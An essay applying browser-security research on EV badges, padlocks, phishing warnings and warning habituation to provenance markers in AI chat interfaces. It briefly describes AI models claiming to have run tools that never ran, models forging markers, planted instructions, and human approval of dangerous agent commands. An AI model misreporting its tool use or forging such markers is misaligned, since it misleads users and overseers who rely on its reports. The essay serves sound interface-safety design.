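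The researchers compared an early version of Firefox 3's identity indicator with their own redesign. Firefox's was a small area beside the address that users had to click to learn what kind of certificate a site had. The redesign was a larger white button with three green lights. One was lit for a site with no trusted certificate, two for an ordinary certificate and three for an EV certificate.

Nobody noticed the original. The redesign did better, but it lost people at every step:

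- 15 of the 28 participants noticed the button.
- 7 noticed that its lights changed from shop to shop.
- 3 used it to decide how far to trust a shop.
- None clicked it for more information.

The eye-tracking data matched what people reported. Those who said they had noticed the button looked at it for about 1.1 seconds at a time, while the others looked at that spot for about a quarter of a second at most. So making a badge bigger can get more people to notice it, but 12 of the 15 who noticed this one did not use it. Some didn't understand it, and others assumed that all the shops were the same.

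The security indicators were all in the browser's frame, and their position was part of the problem. Participants who looked at any indicator spent only 9.5% of their time looking at the frame, and the others spent 4.3%. Both groups otherwise looked at the page, which a forger controls, and 20 of the 28 participants said they judged a site partly by how professional it looked.

Eleven participants looked at a padlock, "https" or the new button during every task. On a ten-point scale, they rated their willingness to pay at 3.4 for shops without a trusted certificate, 5.5 for shops with an ordinary one and 6.0 for shops with an EV certificate. The gap between the last two was not significant. The other participants' ratings did not vary significantly with the certificate. The people who looked may have been more cautious to begin with, so forcing everyone to look wouldn't necessarily produce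 the same differences in ratings.

The study was small, the shops looked nearly identical and nobody bought anything. Several participants noticed the button only toward the end of the session, which suggests that more would have noticed it with more time. The Chrome experiment weakens that suggestion, because browsers had already displayed EV badges for more than a decade.

### The case for keeping the badge

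Certificate authorities objected strongly to the removal. They had a financial interest because they sold EV certificates at a premium, but some of their arguments deserve an answer. Many of these appear in the public mailing list discussion of *Intent to Ship* (Thayer, 2019), Mozilla's announcement about Firefox.

Sectigo argued in *Mozilla's Announced Decision to Remove the Extended Validation UI Indicator* that the Extended Validation (EV) badge was an accurate sign of safety. It cited *Certified Phishing* (Drury and Meyer, 2019), which found that EV certificates made up 0.4% of the certificates on phishing sites but 7% of those on harmless sites. Another survey, of 3,494 encrypted phishing sites, found no EV certificates. Sectigo argued that browsers were at fault if they failed to use such a clear signal.

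By these figures, the presence of a badge is informative, since badges were about 17 times as common on harmless sites as on phishing sites. A missing badge is weak evidence of phishing, because 93% of the harmless sites lacked one, compared with 99.6% of the phishing sites. A user who noticed that the badge was missing and knew nothing else about the site should have raised their estimate of the odds of phishing by only about 7%. A missing badge is a strong warning only when the user knows that the site normally has one.

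Corey Bonnell, a participant in the Mozilla discussion, similarly argued that users would have to memorize which sites always display the badge and leave when it was missing, which few would ever do. Bonnell was replying to a defender of the badge who claimed to check for it on "important pages like Google or PayPal" and to know that both always had one. The defender was mistaken about both sites. Google did not use EV certificates, and another participant pointed out that PayPal's badge had not appeared in Chrome on Windows, the most common combination of browser and operating system, since early 2018.

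Other participants replied that phishing sites didn't buy EV certificates because enough people typed their passwords without the badge. The badge's good record may therefore have depended partly on how few people used it. If users had begun to rely on it, criminals would have had a reason to buy certificates. The researcher Ian Carroll had shown that this was feasible by registering a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments company and obtaining a genuine EV certificate in that name. It took him less than an hour of work and cost $177.

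Sectigo's other main argument was that the badge never had a fair chance, because browsers displayed it inconsistently and kept changing it, and the industry explained it poorly. Sectigo compared it with a seat belt, which people notice is missing because it is always in the same place and they know why it matters. This argument is plausible, and none of the experiments above tested a consistent badge after a serious effort to educate the public.

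The only direct test of training is not encouraging. In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues asked 27 people in September 2006 to sort 12 websites into real and fake. One group read an explanation of EV badges from Internet Explorer 7's help file before seeing the badges. A second group saw the badges without any explanation, and a third saw no badges.

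The badge did not help the untrained group, and no one in it reported using the color of the address bar. Four people in the trained group did. The trained group was more likely to accept a genuine PayPal page that looked odd because it asked for a password without a username. But it was also more likely than the group without badges to accept fakes that imitated a whole browser window. The help file had raised trust in both real and fake sites, much like the hypothetical "verified with tools" badge.

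Jackson and colleagues traced this to another part of the help file, which described the browser's phishing warnings. Several people concluded that every fake site would trigger a warning. When none appeared, they assumed the site was safe and ignored the missing badge. The groups were small, and the researchers planned a further study with training on the badge alone, so the result doesn't rule out that better training could help. But it shows how explaining one safeguard can make people less careful about another. A company that tells users "Claude shows you when it searches" or "ChatGPT flags uncertain answers" could have the same problem if users start to assume that an answer without a notice is reliable.

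### What carries over to AI chat

Like the people in the browser studies, people who use AI are focused on a task other than checking whether to trust what they see. Someone who asks an assistant for a sales total may judge the answer by how polished and specific it is, even if the figure is invented, much as shoppers judged a site by its appearance.

Both groups also learn from experience that a missing sign rarely matters. Nearly every visit in the Chrome experiment was to a genuine site, and most AI answers without a marker are fine too. At the rate of severe overselling that Transluce found in real coding sessions, a user who carefully checked every session would find a case in about 1 of every 55, and not all of those would involve a tool that never ran. Few people keep up a check that so rarely finds a problem. Keeping it up is even harder when the missing marker might have an innocent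 explanation, such as an invisible tool call or a button that has moved into a menu. These explanations, which are often true, reassure users in the same way as the bank's maintenance notice.

The presence of a marker should be easier to notice in an AI interface than in a browser, because the marker can go directly beside the figure it refers to, where the user is already reading. A browser badge sits outside the page, in a strip that Sobey's participants looked at for less than a tenth of the time. Being close may not help people notice that a marker is missing, though. The customer's picture was also right beside the password box, and replacing it stopped only 2 of 25 people from entering their passwords. Putting a marker inside the answer also puts it where the model can draw convincing copies.

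AI users have better clues than web users about when to expect a marker. EV pages accounted for about 6% of page visits in the Chrome experiment, and nothing on a web page indicated whether it should have a badge. In a chat, users can often tell from their own question whether the answer should have a marker. For example, adding up 5,000 rows of a spreadsheet clearly calls for code, so a user can expect a marker even if the answer doesn't mention code.

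Acting on a missing marker also takes less effort in a chat. A bank customer who became suspicious had to give up on the task, while an AI user can ask the assistant to run the calculation and see whether a marker appears. The marker's accuracy is also less likely to fall as people start to rely on it. Phishers choose methods that get past whatever users check, but many of the fabrications in Gurram's tests came from a runtime that failed to stop the model at the right moment. However, outsiders who plant instructions in web pages or documents can adapt as phishers do.

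An AI application has a record of whether a tool ran, so it can fill the blank space with a line such as "No code was run for this answer", and users would no longer have to notice that a badge is missing. Browsers could not do this with EV because they could not distinguish an impostor's site from that of a small shop that had never bought a badge. Chrome made a similar change for encryption by labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure", as The Register noted. But the line would also appear under correct answers that needed no tool, so users would still have to judge when it mattered.

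## What people take a badge to mean

A user who notices a marker also has to understand what it covers, which is usually one narrow fact. A browser's padlock meant that the connection was encrypted, so nobody on the network could read or alter data sent between the user and the website, but a fraudulent site could have an encrypted connection too. Similarly, a "ran code" line means only that a program ran.

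Many people read more into the padlock than encryption, which is one reason Google eventually removed it from Chrome's address bar.

### The padlock survey

Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users for Google. Each person saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop whose address bar had a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon. They rated how trustworthy and secure the shop seemed and whether they would probably continue with an order. At the end, the researchers showed everyone the padlock and asked them to tick what it meant.

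Only 11% of respondents ticked connection security alone as the meaning of the padlock. Another 59% ticked it along with other meanings, and 30% expected some other protection instead, such as against phishing. About half of all respondents thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site.

The 11% figure is a strict measure, because ticking an extra box is easy and some of the 74% who ticked "the website is secure" may have been thinking of the connection. Open questions give a better impression of what people know. When Felt, Reeder and colleagues asked 733 Chrome users to describe the green padlock in their own words (*Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, 2016), only about 3% wrote that it meant the site was trustworthy. Those volunteers were unusually keen on technology, so the general public would probably do worse. Even on a generous reading of the later survey,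 30% of people missed the padlock's actual meaning.

Among people who mentioned the padlock when explaining their ratings, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

Removing the padlock had a large effect on whether people said they would continue with their order. The table gives the share who said they probably would. The 63% for the neutral icon is calculated from the other figures.

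| Address bar | Everyone | People who mentioned the padlock or its absence | People who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 63% |
| Neutral icon | 53% | 21% | 63% |
| No icon | 50% | 17% | 61% |

People who didn't mention the padlock were about equally willing to order with or without it. The drop in willingness to order came from the roughly one in four who mentioned that it was missing, and most of them would have abandoned the order.

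The researchers then showed everyone the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon, which stated that the connection was secure. Among people who had mentioned the missing padlock, 78% were now willing to order. Some of them may have been worried specifically about encryption, which the panel covered. But the panel contained nothing about whether an unfamiliar shop would send the goods, so a precise statement about the connection may have reassured people about the shop as well.

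### Why the Chrome experiment found no such effect

Millions of users carried on as before when Chrome hid the EV badge from them. One reason the survey's result differed is that its participants were asked to judge a shop's trustworthiness, which made them look for clues, while the Chrome users were given no such task. The survey's shop was also unfamiliar, and participants lost nothing by giving up an imaginary order. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspected that real shoppers would think less about the padlock and be more determined to buy.

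The experiments also removed different signs. Chrome hid only the company's name and left the padlock, which people knew much better. In a survey of 1,242 people in the US and UK, Thompson and colleagues asked how comfortable they would feel logging in to PayPal or HSBC. Showing some of them an EV badge with the wrong country code, such as Russia's, made no significant difference. At most 2% of those who explained their answers mentioned the EV badge, while between 16% and 35%, depending on the version they saw, mentioned the padlock or "https". So asking people to think about security isn't enough if they don't know the sign.

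A missing sign seems to change decisions mainly when people both know the sign and have a reason to look for it. In the 2007 bank study, people were busy with errands and nobody had asked them to judge the site, and they all carried on when the padlock was missing.

A study that asks people to rate how trustworthy AI answers seem with and without a marker resembles the padlock survey, and it will probably overstate the marker's effect on someone who just wants a sales total.

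### How phishing sites got the padlock

Overrating the padlock did less harm when few phishing sites had one. According to Felt and colleagues, certificates used to be too much trouble for a typical phishing site to get. They later became free and automatic. The security company PhishLabs found certificates on about 5% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2016 and 49% two years later, according to Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock*. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, put the share at almost three-quarters by the end of 2019 in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report*, and later reported that it levelled off at about 83% in early 2021.

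By late 2020, encryption had become more common on phishing sites (84%) than on websites in general (66.8%), according to APWG's *Phishing Attacks Double in 2020 and October Shatters All-Time Monthly Records*.

Years of security advice had made this worse. The FBI acknowledged in *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns* (2019) that training had encouraged people to look for the lock icon and that criminals were exploiting the resulting trust. It advised people not to trust a site just because it had a lock or "https" in its address.

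It is harder to show that encryption made phishing more successful. *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, by Ma, Reynolds and colleagues, describes a test on 266 IT staff at a university in March 2018. The staff received a fake email warning that their device might be compromised and asking them to log in. The link and fake login page used HTTP, the web's protocol, for half of the staff and HTTPS, its encrypted form, for the other half. The researchers excluded people who seemed to be toying with the site or to have seen through the exercise.

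| | HTTPS | HTTP |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 125 | 122 |
| Recorded as opened | 65 | 75 |
| Clicked the link | 47 | 45 |
| Entered a password | 32 | 25 |

Of the people who opened the email, 72% clicked the HTTPS link and 60% clicked the HTTP link. Of those who reached the fake page, 68% entered a password on the HTTPS version and 56% on the HTTP version. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.17 and p = 0.31).

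The gap in clicks is even weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. Of everyone who received the email, 38% of the HTTPS group and 37% of the HTTP group clicked the link. The 12-point gap appears only because the HTTPS group had fewer recorded openings. The researchers could record an opening only if the email program loaded a logo. They would have needed more than 200 openers in each group to reliably detect a real 12-point difference.

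The exercise therefore leaves the question open. Its participants also knew more about security than most people, so a similar test on the general public might find a larger effect. Ten of the victims answered a follow-up survey, and six said they had entered their password because the page looked legitimate.

### Why Chrome replaced the padlock

According to security researcher Helme (2023), Google first removed the word "Secure" from Chrome's address bar, then the green color, then "https://" and finally the padlock itself.

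Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) explains why Chrome decided to replace the padlock. In 2013 only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, so a padlock drew attention to an unusual protection. By 2023 over 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, and so did nearly all phishing sites. Google had redesigned the icon in 2016 to make it clearer, but its survey still found that only 11% of people understood it precisely. Chrome's developers chose a settings icon partly because it "does not imply 'trustworthy'", and scheduled the change for September 2023.

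Chrome's developers first tried a neutral icon on some users, who opened the site controls more often and expressed no confusion. The survey had suggested that many people would abandon their orders, but the Chromium Blog gives no figures for purchases.

Chrome continued to label unencrypted connections as insecure. In October 2026 it began asking all users by default for permission before opening one, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. Chrome now warns about the rare unencrypted connection and shows no badge of approval for ordinary encrypted ones.

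### When almost everything has a badge

The padlock's decline follows from a simple rule about evidence. For a website, it is:

odds that a site with a badge is honest = odds that any site is honest × (share of honest sites with the badge ÷ share of dishonest sites with the badge).

In 2016, a little over half of page loads used HTTPS, compared with about 5% of phishing sites. If page loads stand in for visits to honest sites, a padlock multiplied the odds that a site was honest by about 10. By the early 2020s the shares were roughly 95% and 83%, and a padlock multiplied the odds by only about 1.1. These figures are rough because they compare visits with sites, but the fall is far too large for that to explain it. The padlock still meant the same thing about the connection, but it barely helped users tell honest sites from dishonest ones.

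A missing padlock became more informative over the same period. In 2016 nearly half of ordinary page loads were unencrypted, so a missing padlock meant little. By the 2020s only about 5% were unencrypted, compared with about 17% of phishing sites. But by then users rarely saw an unencrypted page, and most phishing sites were encrypted.

The same could happen to AI markers even if no criminals were involved. Suppose an assistant uses tools so readily that it runs one for 98% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Seeing a marker would then multiply the odds that an answer is correct by less than 1.1. The small Llama model that called a tool for almost every question is already close to this. Felt and colleagues describe an extreme case, UC Browser for iOS, which displayed a green shield on every site whether or not the connection was secure.

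### A program that runs and computes the wrong thing

Suppose a shop owner uploads this spreadsheet and asks an assistant for the average order value.

| Order | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Lamp | $40 |
| 101 | Shade | $35 |
| 101 | Bulbs | $25 |
| 102 | Rug | $60 |
| 103 | Chair | $90 |
| 103 | Cushion | $50 |

The three orders come to $300, so the average order is worth $100. But the spreadsheet has one row per item, and a model that overlooks this might simply average the last column:

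`df["Amount"].mean()`

The program divides $300 by six and returns 50. The correct program first adds up each order and then takes the average:

`df.groupby("Order")["Amount"].sum().mean()`

It returns 100. Both programs run without an error, and the assistant reports each output faithfully. The application truthfully displays "ran code" beside "Your average order value is $50" and would display the same line beside the correct figure.

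The owner could spot the mistake in this small table. With 5,000 rows, $50 would look as plausible as $100, and checking it would mean reading the code or redoing the calculation. Programmers know that code often runs without errors and still gives the wrong answer, but someone who has never programmed may reasonably think that "the computer worked it out" means the figure is right. The marker could then discourage the check that would catch the error. Readers could similarly mistake a list of citations for evidence that the sources support the answer.

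### Choosing the words

Better wording might prevent some of this, since browser research shows that people respond to the exact words in a badge. Felt and colleagues put seven different labels beside the same green padlock and asked roughly 300 Americans per label how they would react. The table gives five of the labels.

| Label beside the padlock | Would browse normally | Would leave the site |
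|---|---|---|
| https | 51% | 20% |
| Secure | 41% | 17% |
| Safe | 37% | 26% |
| Encrypted | 33% | 28% |
| Private | 25% | 28% |

"Encrypted" is probably the most accurate plain description of what the padlock meant, but it reassured fewer people than "Secure". Google chose "Secure" because it tested well in a survey and was less technical than "https", but later removed the label. The survey measured how people reacted to a properly encrypted site, so reassuring labels scored well. It couldn't show whether a label helped people tell honest sites from dishonest ones.

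The next table compares four possible labels for an AI answer. The inferences come from the browser research and the shop example, not from a test on AI users.

| Label | What a reader would probably infer | Beside the wrong $50 answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Verified" | Something checked the answer and found it correct. | False |
| "Ran code" | A program calculated the figure. | True, but easy to mistake for "correct" |
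| "Output shown below" | The program's result is available for comparison. | True, and the output matches the wrong answer |
| "Averaged 6 rows" | The program took an average over six entries. | True, and a clue for an owner who had three orders |

"Verified" is a poor choice for a marker that records only whether a tool ran. Like "Secure", it doesn't specify what the badge covers, and many readers will assume it covers everything they care about. A company should use the word only when something has checked the answer, and should say what the check covered.

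The badge "Ran code" is accurate and short, but it doesn't show which numbers the program produced. A reader may therefore trust every number in the answer when the program produced only one.

"Output shown below" implies less and lets the reader compare the answer with the output. That comparison would catch a misreported result, such as one with swapped digits. It would not help with the average order value, and the matching figures might even make the owner more confident. The output also has to be visible below the label. If it sits behind a button, few people will open it, judging by how rarely Chrome users opened the site-information box.

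Of these labels, only a description of the calculation, such as "averaged 3 orders", might expose the wrong program, and only to a reader who knows how many orders to expect. It is also the hardest label to produce reliably. If the model writes the description, it can be as wrong as the rest of the answer. An application could generate accurate descriptions of simple built-in operations, such as averaging a column, but would struggle with an arbitrary Python script.

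A company could test these labels by measuring which one gives people the most discernment between the $100 answer and the $50 answer.

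## Warnings that interrupt, and how repetition weakens them

A label only helps users who read it, but software can reach the others by interrupting them. A passive indicator, such as a padlock or a "ran code" line, stays in the interface while the user works, whereas an active warning stops the task until the user responds. In the 2007 bank study, a full-page warning stopped many customers who had continued despite the missing padlock.

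If an answer contains "I ran the script" but the runtime has no record of a tool call, an AI application could interrupt the user by covering the answer with a warning. Browser makers have tried both interrupting and non-interrupting warnings against phishing. Their results show that interruptions get more attention, but that repetition reduces that attention.

### From toolbars to full-page warnings

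Some early anti-phishing tools were toolbars that displayed passive warnings about the current website. Wu, Miller and Garfinkel (2006), in *Do security toolbars actually prevent phishing attacks?*, tested them on 30 role-playing participants. According to the summary in Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), 20 of the 30 fell for at least one fake site. Many participants didn't notice the toolbars, and others did but trusted the site anyway because it looked legitimate.

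Wu and colleagues then gave ten people pop-up warnings that they had to respond to. Nobody entered a password on the fake PayPal site, but four people fell for a fake shopping wish list, perhaps because they had less to lose there. The experiment was too small to show much more than that pop-up warnings can fail too.

In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) compared active and passive warnings. They told 60 people that the study was about online shopping and had them buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent a fake email in that company's name, threatening to cancel the order unless the customer followed a link. The link led to a copy of the company's login page, and the browser showed one of three warnings or none.

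| Warning | People | Followed a link | Entered their details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, active | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, active | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning had the same result as no warning. It was a small box whose only option was to dismiss it. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user was already typing a password, the next keystroke closed it. Six of the ten people missed it at least once for this reason.

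Both active warnings worked better than the passive one, but Firefox's worked much better than Internet Explorer's. Familiarity may explain some of the difference. Internet Explorer used a similar page for certificate problems, which are often harmless. Half of its users said they had seen the phishing warning before, compared with a fifth of Firefox users. People who recognized a warning were more likely to ignore it (a correlation of 0.51) and less likely to read all of it. "Oh, I always ignore those," one said. But participants used the browser they already had at home, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

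A warning could work even when users didn't read it in full. All 20 Firefox users left the site, though only 13 read the whole warning. Two Internet Explorer users thought the site was broken, so they closed the warning and clicked the link in the email again, repeating this four or five times. They were still safe because closing the warning also closed the site.

Eleven of the Firefox users checked the web address or the email after they saw the warning, though these clues had been on the screen all along. An interruption in an AI chat could similarly get users to look at a tool record that they would otherwise never open, but they might still misread it. Three people who saw Internet Explorer's active warning also checked for clues and wrongly concluded that the site was genuine.

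### Warnings in ordinary browsing

Laboratory studies had made warnings look ineffective, partly because participants feel safe in a laboratory and want to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt studied people using their own browsers. They recorded 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013, from users who had agreed to share statistics. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

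| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed most warnings in five of the six types. Nearly all of the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while certificate warnings often came from a badly configured site rather than an attack. Someone who clicked through a certificate warning may therefore have been either careless or right to do so.

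The large gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings has several possible causes. One is that Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site and Chrome did not. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one faulty site after a warning but visits another nine times. Because the rate is calculated per warning rather than per user, the same behavior produces a rate of 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten).

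Within Chrome, the most common certificate problem was also the one that users dismissed most often and fastest.

| Problem | Share of certificate warnings | Clicked through | Time by which users had clicked through about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong site name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue. The evidence is suggestive, but it covers only three kinds of problem, which differ in more than frequency. A site whose certificate has an unknown issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so its regular users expect it, whereas an expired certificate surprises users of a site that worked last week.

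Requiring more clicks did not seem to deter users much. Chrome's users got past malware warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. In Firefox, 84% of people who opened the last certificate dialog confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see the warning and then click whatever they need to. Users also rarely sought an explanation, clicking "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

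### What a redesign changed

Google set out to improve Chrome's certificate warning. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues had already tested six designs, and a version of Firefox's warning raised the share of warnings that Chrome users obeyed to 44%. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes the next attempt. They rewrote the text in plainer language, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced". In the summer of 2014 they tested combinations of the old and new versions on users of pre-release Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings for each combination.

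| Text | Design | Users who left the site |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the design. When Google released the gray version to everyone, the share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

The new text did little to help people understand the danger. In a separate survey, the researchers asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked getting malicious software or having a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49% correctly chose the hacker reading the email, up from 38% with the old text but no better than guessing. When asked what a hacker might see if they ignored the warning on Bank of America's site, most people ticked everything on the list, including documents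 on their own computer.

Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings were about real attacks. The redesign may have protected many people from attackers, or mostly turned them away from harmless sites with bad certificates. If it made people heed warnings more often by the same amount in both cases, discernment did not change, as with the hypothetical "verified with tools" badge.

More encouragingly, the redesigned warning stayed effective for months, even though people often respond to a new warning just because it is new. Felt and colleagues point out that most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so the warning had little chance to become routine.

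### Why people stop seeing a warning

A person may click through a warning in 1.5 seconds for any of several reasons, each with a different remedy. Researchers often blame habituation, in which a person's response to something weakens as it repeats, without any decision on their part. Other people dismiss a warning deliberately because they have read it and think the risk is small. Others are tired of making decisions and would click through almost anything.

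| Cause | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The warning looks as it always does, and the person barely takes it in. | A new appearance, or some time without the warning |
| Deliberate dismissal | The person understands the warning and decides to go ahead. | Fewer false alarms |
| Fatigue | The person has faced too many decisions and stops weighing them. | Fewer decisions of every kind |

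Egelman's study has examples of the first two. One participant ignored a phishing warning because "my own PC constantly bombards me with similar messages", which sounds like habituation, or perhaps fatigue. Another read the warning and reasoned that it couldn't be very serious if it offered a way to continue. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found similar reasoning about Chrome's malware warnings. People's responses depended on whether they had visited the site before, which is hard to explain by habituation because the warning looks the same in both cases.

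Because behavior alone fits several explanations, researchers at Brigham Young University used functional MRI, which tracks activity in different parts of the brain. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) point out in *From Warning to Wallpaper* that earlier work had only inferred habituation or measured it indirectly. The brain usually responds more weakly when a person sees the same image again, an effect neuroscientists call repetition suppression. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) treat this effect as habituation in the brain.

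In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

Because a scan lasts about an hour and people see real warnings over weeks, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people through a five-day workweek. Attention to the warnings fell within each day and partly recovered by the next, after a night without warnings. The recovery was too small to stop attention from falling over the week, according to a passage from the researchers quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018). An AI user who sees provenance markers every working day would presumably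 never get a long enough break for their attention to recover fully.

The team also tested a remedy, the polymorphic warning, which looks different each time it appears. Four variations were enough for it to hold people's attention much better than an ordinary warning throughout the five days.

A stronger brain response to a changed picture doesn't prove that anyone read it, since the visual system responds to any novelty. The team's three-week field experiment, reported in *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), is better evidence. It tracked how people responded to warnings about the permissions that mobile apps requested. People heeded the ordinary warnings less and less, but with the changing warnings the decline was much slower and the rate was still high at the end. Both groups had the same opportunity to learn that ignoring a warning did no harm, so deliberate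 dismissal doesn't easily explain the gap. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) says people heeded the changing warnings "20 percent more of the time", which could mean 20 percentage points or a relative increase of a fifth.

Changing the look makes more sense for a warning that appears when no tool ran than for a marker that appears when one did. It would be easy to vary the color or shape of a "ran code" line in the same way, and people might notice it for longer, but they need to notice when the line is missing, and then there is nothing to vary. Variation would also give up the consistency that Sectigo thought a badge needed, and a marker that looked different every day would be easier to imitate.

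Other designs force people to attend to the important part of a message. Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues added small hurdles to dialogs that asked people to install software, and Felt and colleagues report that these helped people make better decisions. In a 2014 experiment, Bravo-Lillo's team had people respond to one dialog repeatedly, then changed the text in one field. With an ordinary dialog, people who had seen many repetitions were about a third as likely to respond to the change as those who had seen few. When people had to interact with the field, for example by typing out its contents, extra repetition did not have this effect.

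This seems to contradict Akhawe and Felt's finding that extra clicks hardly matter, but the hurdles were different. Users can click a second "Proceed" button without reading anything, but they have to look at a publisher's name to type it out. Before a user copies a figure that no tool produced, a chat interface could ask them to retype it. Few people would put up with that on every answer, and users also resist forced pauses before accepting AI advice.

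### When the thing to notice is rare

Even a user who never habituated and always meant to check could easily overlook a missing marker, because missing markers are rare. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it seldom appears.

The best-known demonstration is a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People looked for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, much like an airport screener checking bags. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, about 16% when one in ten did, and about 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who rarely found one got used to answering "no" and gave up looking sooner.

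Rarity and habituation are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. Habituation depends on how often people have seen the marker, while the rarity effect depends on how rarely the thing they are looking for appears. A user of a good AI assistant faces both. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a day that call for a tool, and the assistant skips the tool once in 300. The user sees 299 genuine markers for each missing one, and the first missing marker comes after 15 working days, when the user is already used to seeing the marker.

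This user probably misses it more often than the 30% Wolfe found. His participants only had to search for an object, but the AI user has to notice that something is absent while reading an answer.

The effect also gets worse as assistants improve. An assistant that skips the tool once in 3,000 questions produces a tenth as many fabrications as one that skips it once in 300, but the user is probably less likely to catch each one. The user is still better off overall, as long as the rarer errors don't do more harm because nobody is looking for them any more.

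An active warning is less affected when unmarked answers are rare, because the application finds the one among 300 and the user only has to respond when it is pointed out. In this respect a warning benefits from being rare, as Chrome's certificate warning seems to have done. This holds only if nearly all of the warnings are right, and they won't be if a model writes "I checked" often enough without claiming to have used a tool.

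### How closely people check AI agents

Users of programming agents have been through something close to this experiment. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Each request is a mild active warning, since the agent can't continue until the user answers.

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which attributes this to "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. Users seem more likely to let Claude Code run without asking as they gain experience. New users do so in about 20% of sessions,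 according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rises to more than 40% by around the 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with both careful review and inattention. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 97% of them, and someone who approves nearly everything without reading could reach the same rate. Turning off the requests can also be sensible, for example in a sandbox where the agent can't do much damage. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, which shows that they read some of what the agent presents, though people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as wanting a different approach.

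To measure attention to permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study, but weren't told which behavior it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the text contained enough information to recognize most of them as dangerous.

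The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't report how often they approved harmless commands, but if they did so at the same 97% rate as ordinary users, their discernment fell from about 14 points to about 2.

Habituation would produce that decline, but so would fatigue and rarity, and the experiment can't separate the three. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. Most of the failure was there from the start, since 83% of the early commands got through before the session had time to wear anyone down. The professional testers may have already had years of practice at clicking "approve", or may not have cared what happened to a test environment that wasn't theirs. The bank customers in 2007 were more careful with their own accounts than people playing a role,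 so developers working on their own code would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also published these figures to promote the automated check that replaces the requests.

Even so, the testers had advantages over someone reading an AI answer in a chat. The request stopped their work, showed them the dangerous command and required a click. A missing "ran code" line does none of this, so the user can paste the invented figure into a spreadsheet without being asked about it.

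## Who can forge a marker

A user who checks every answer for a missing "ran code" line assumes that only the application can produce one. If the model can write a convincing copy, even a careful user will accept a figure the model invented. A marker therefore shows that a tool ran only if it appears in a part of the interface that only the application can write to.

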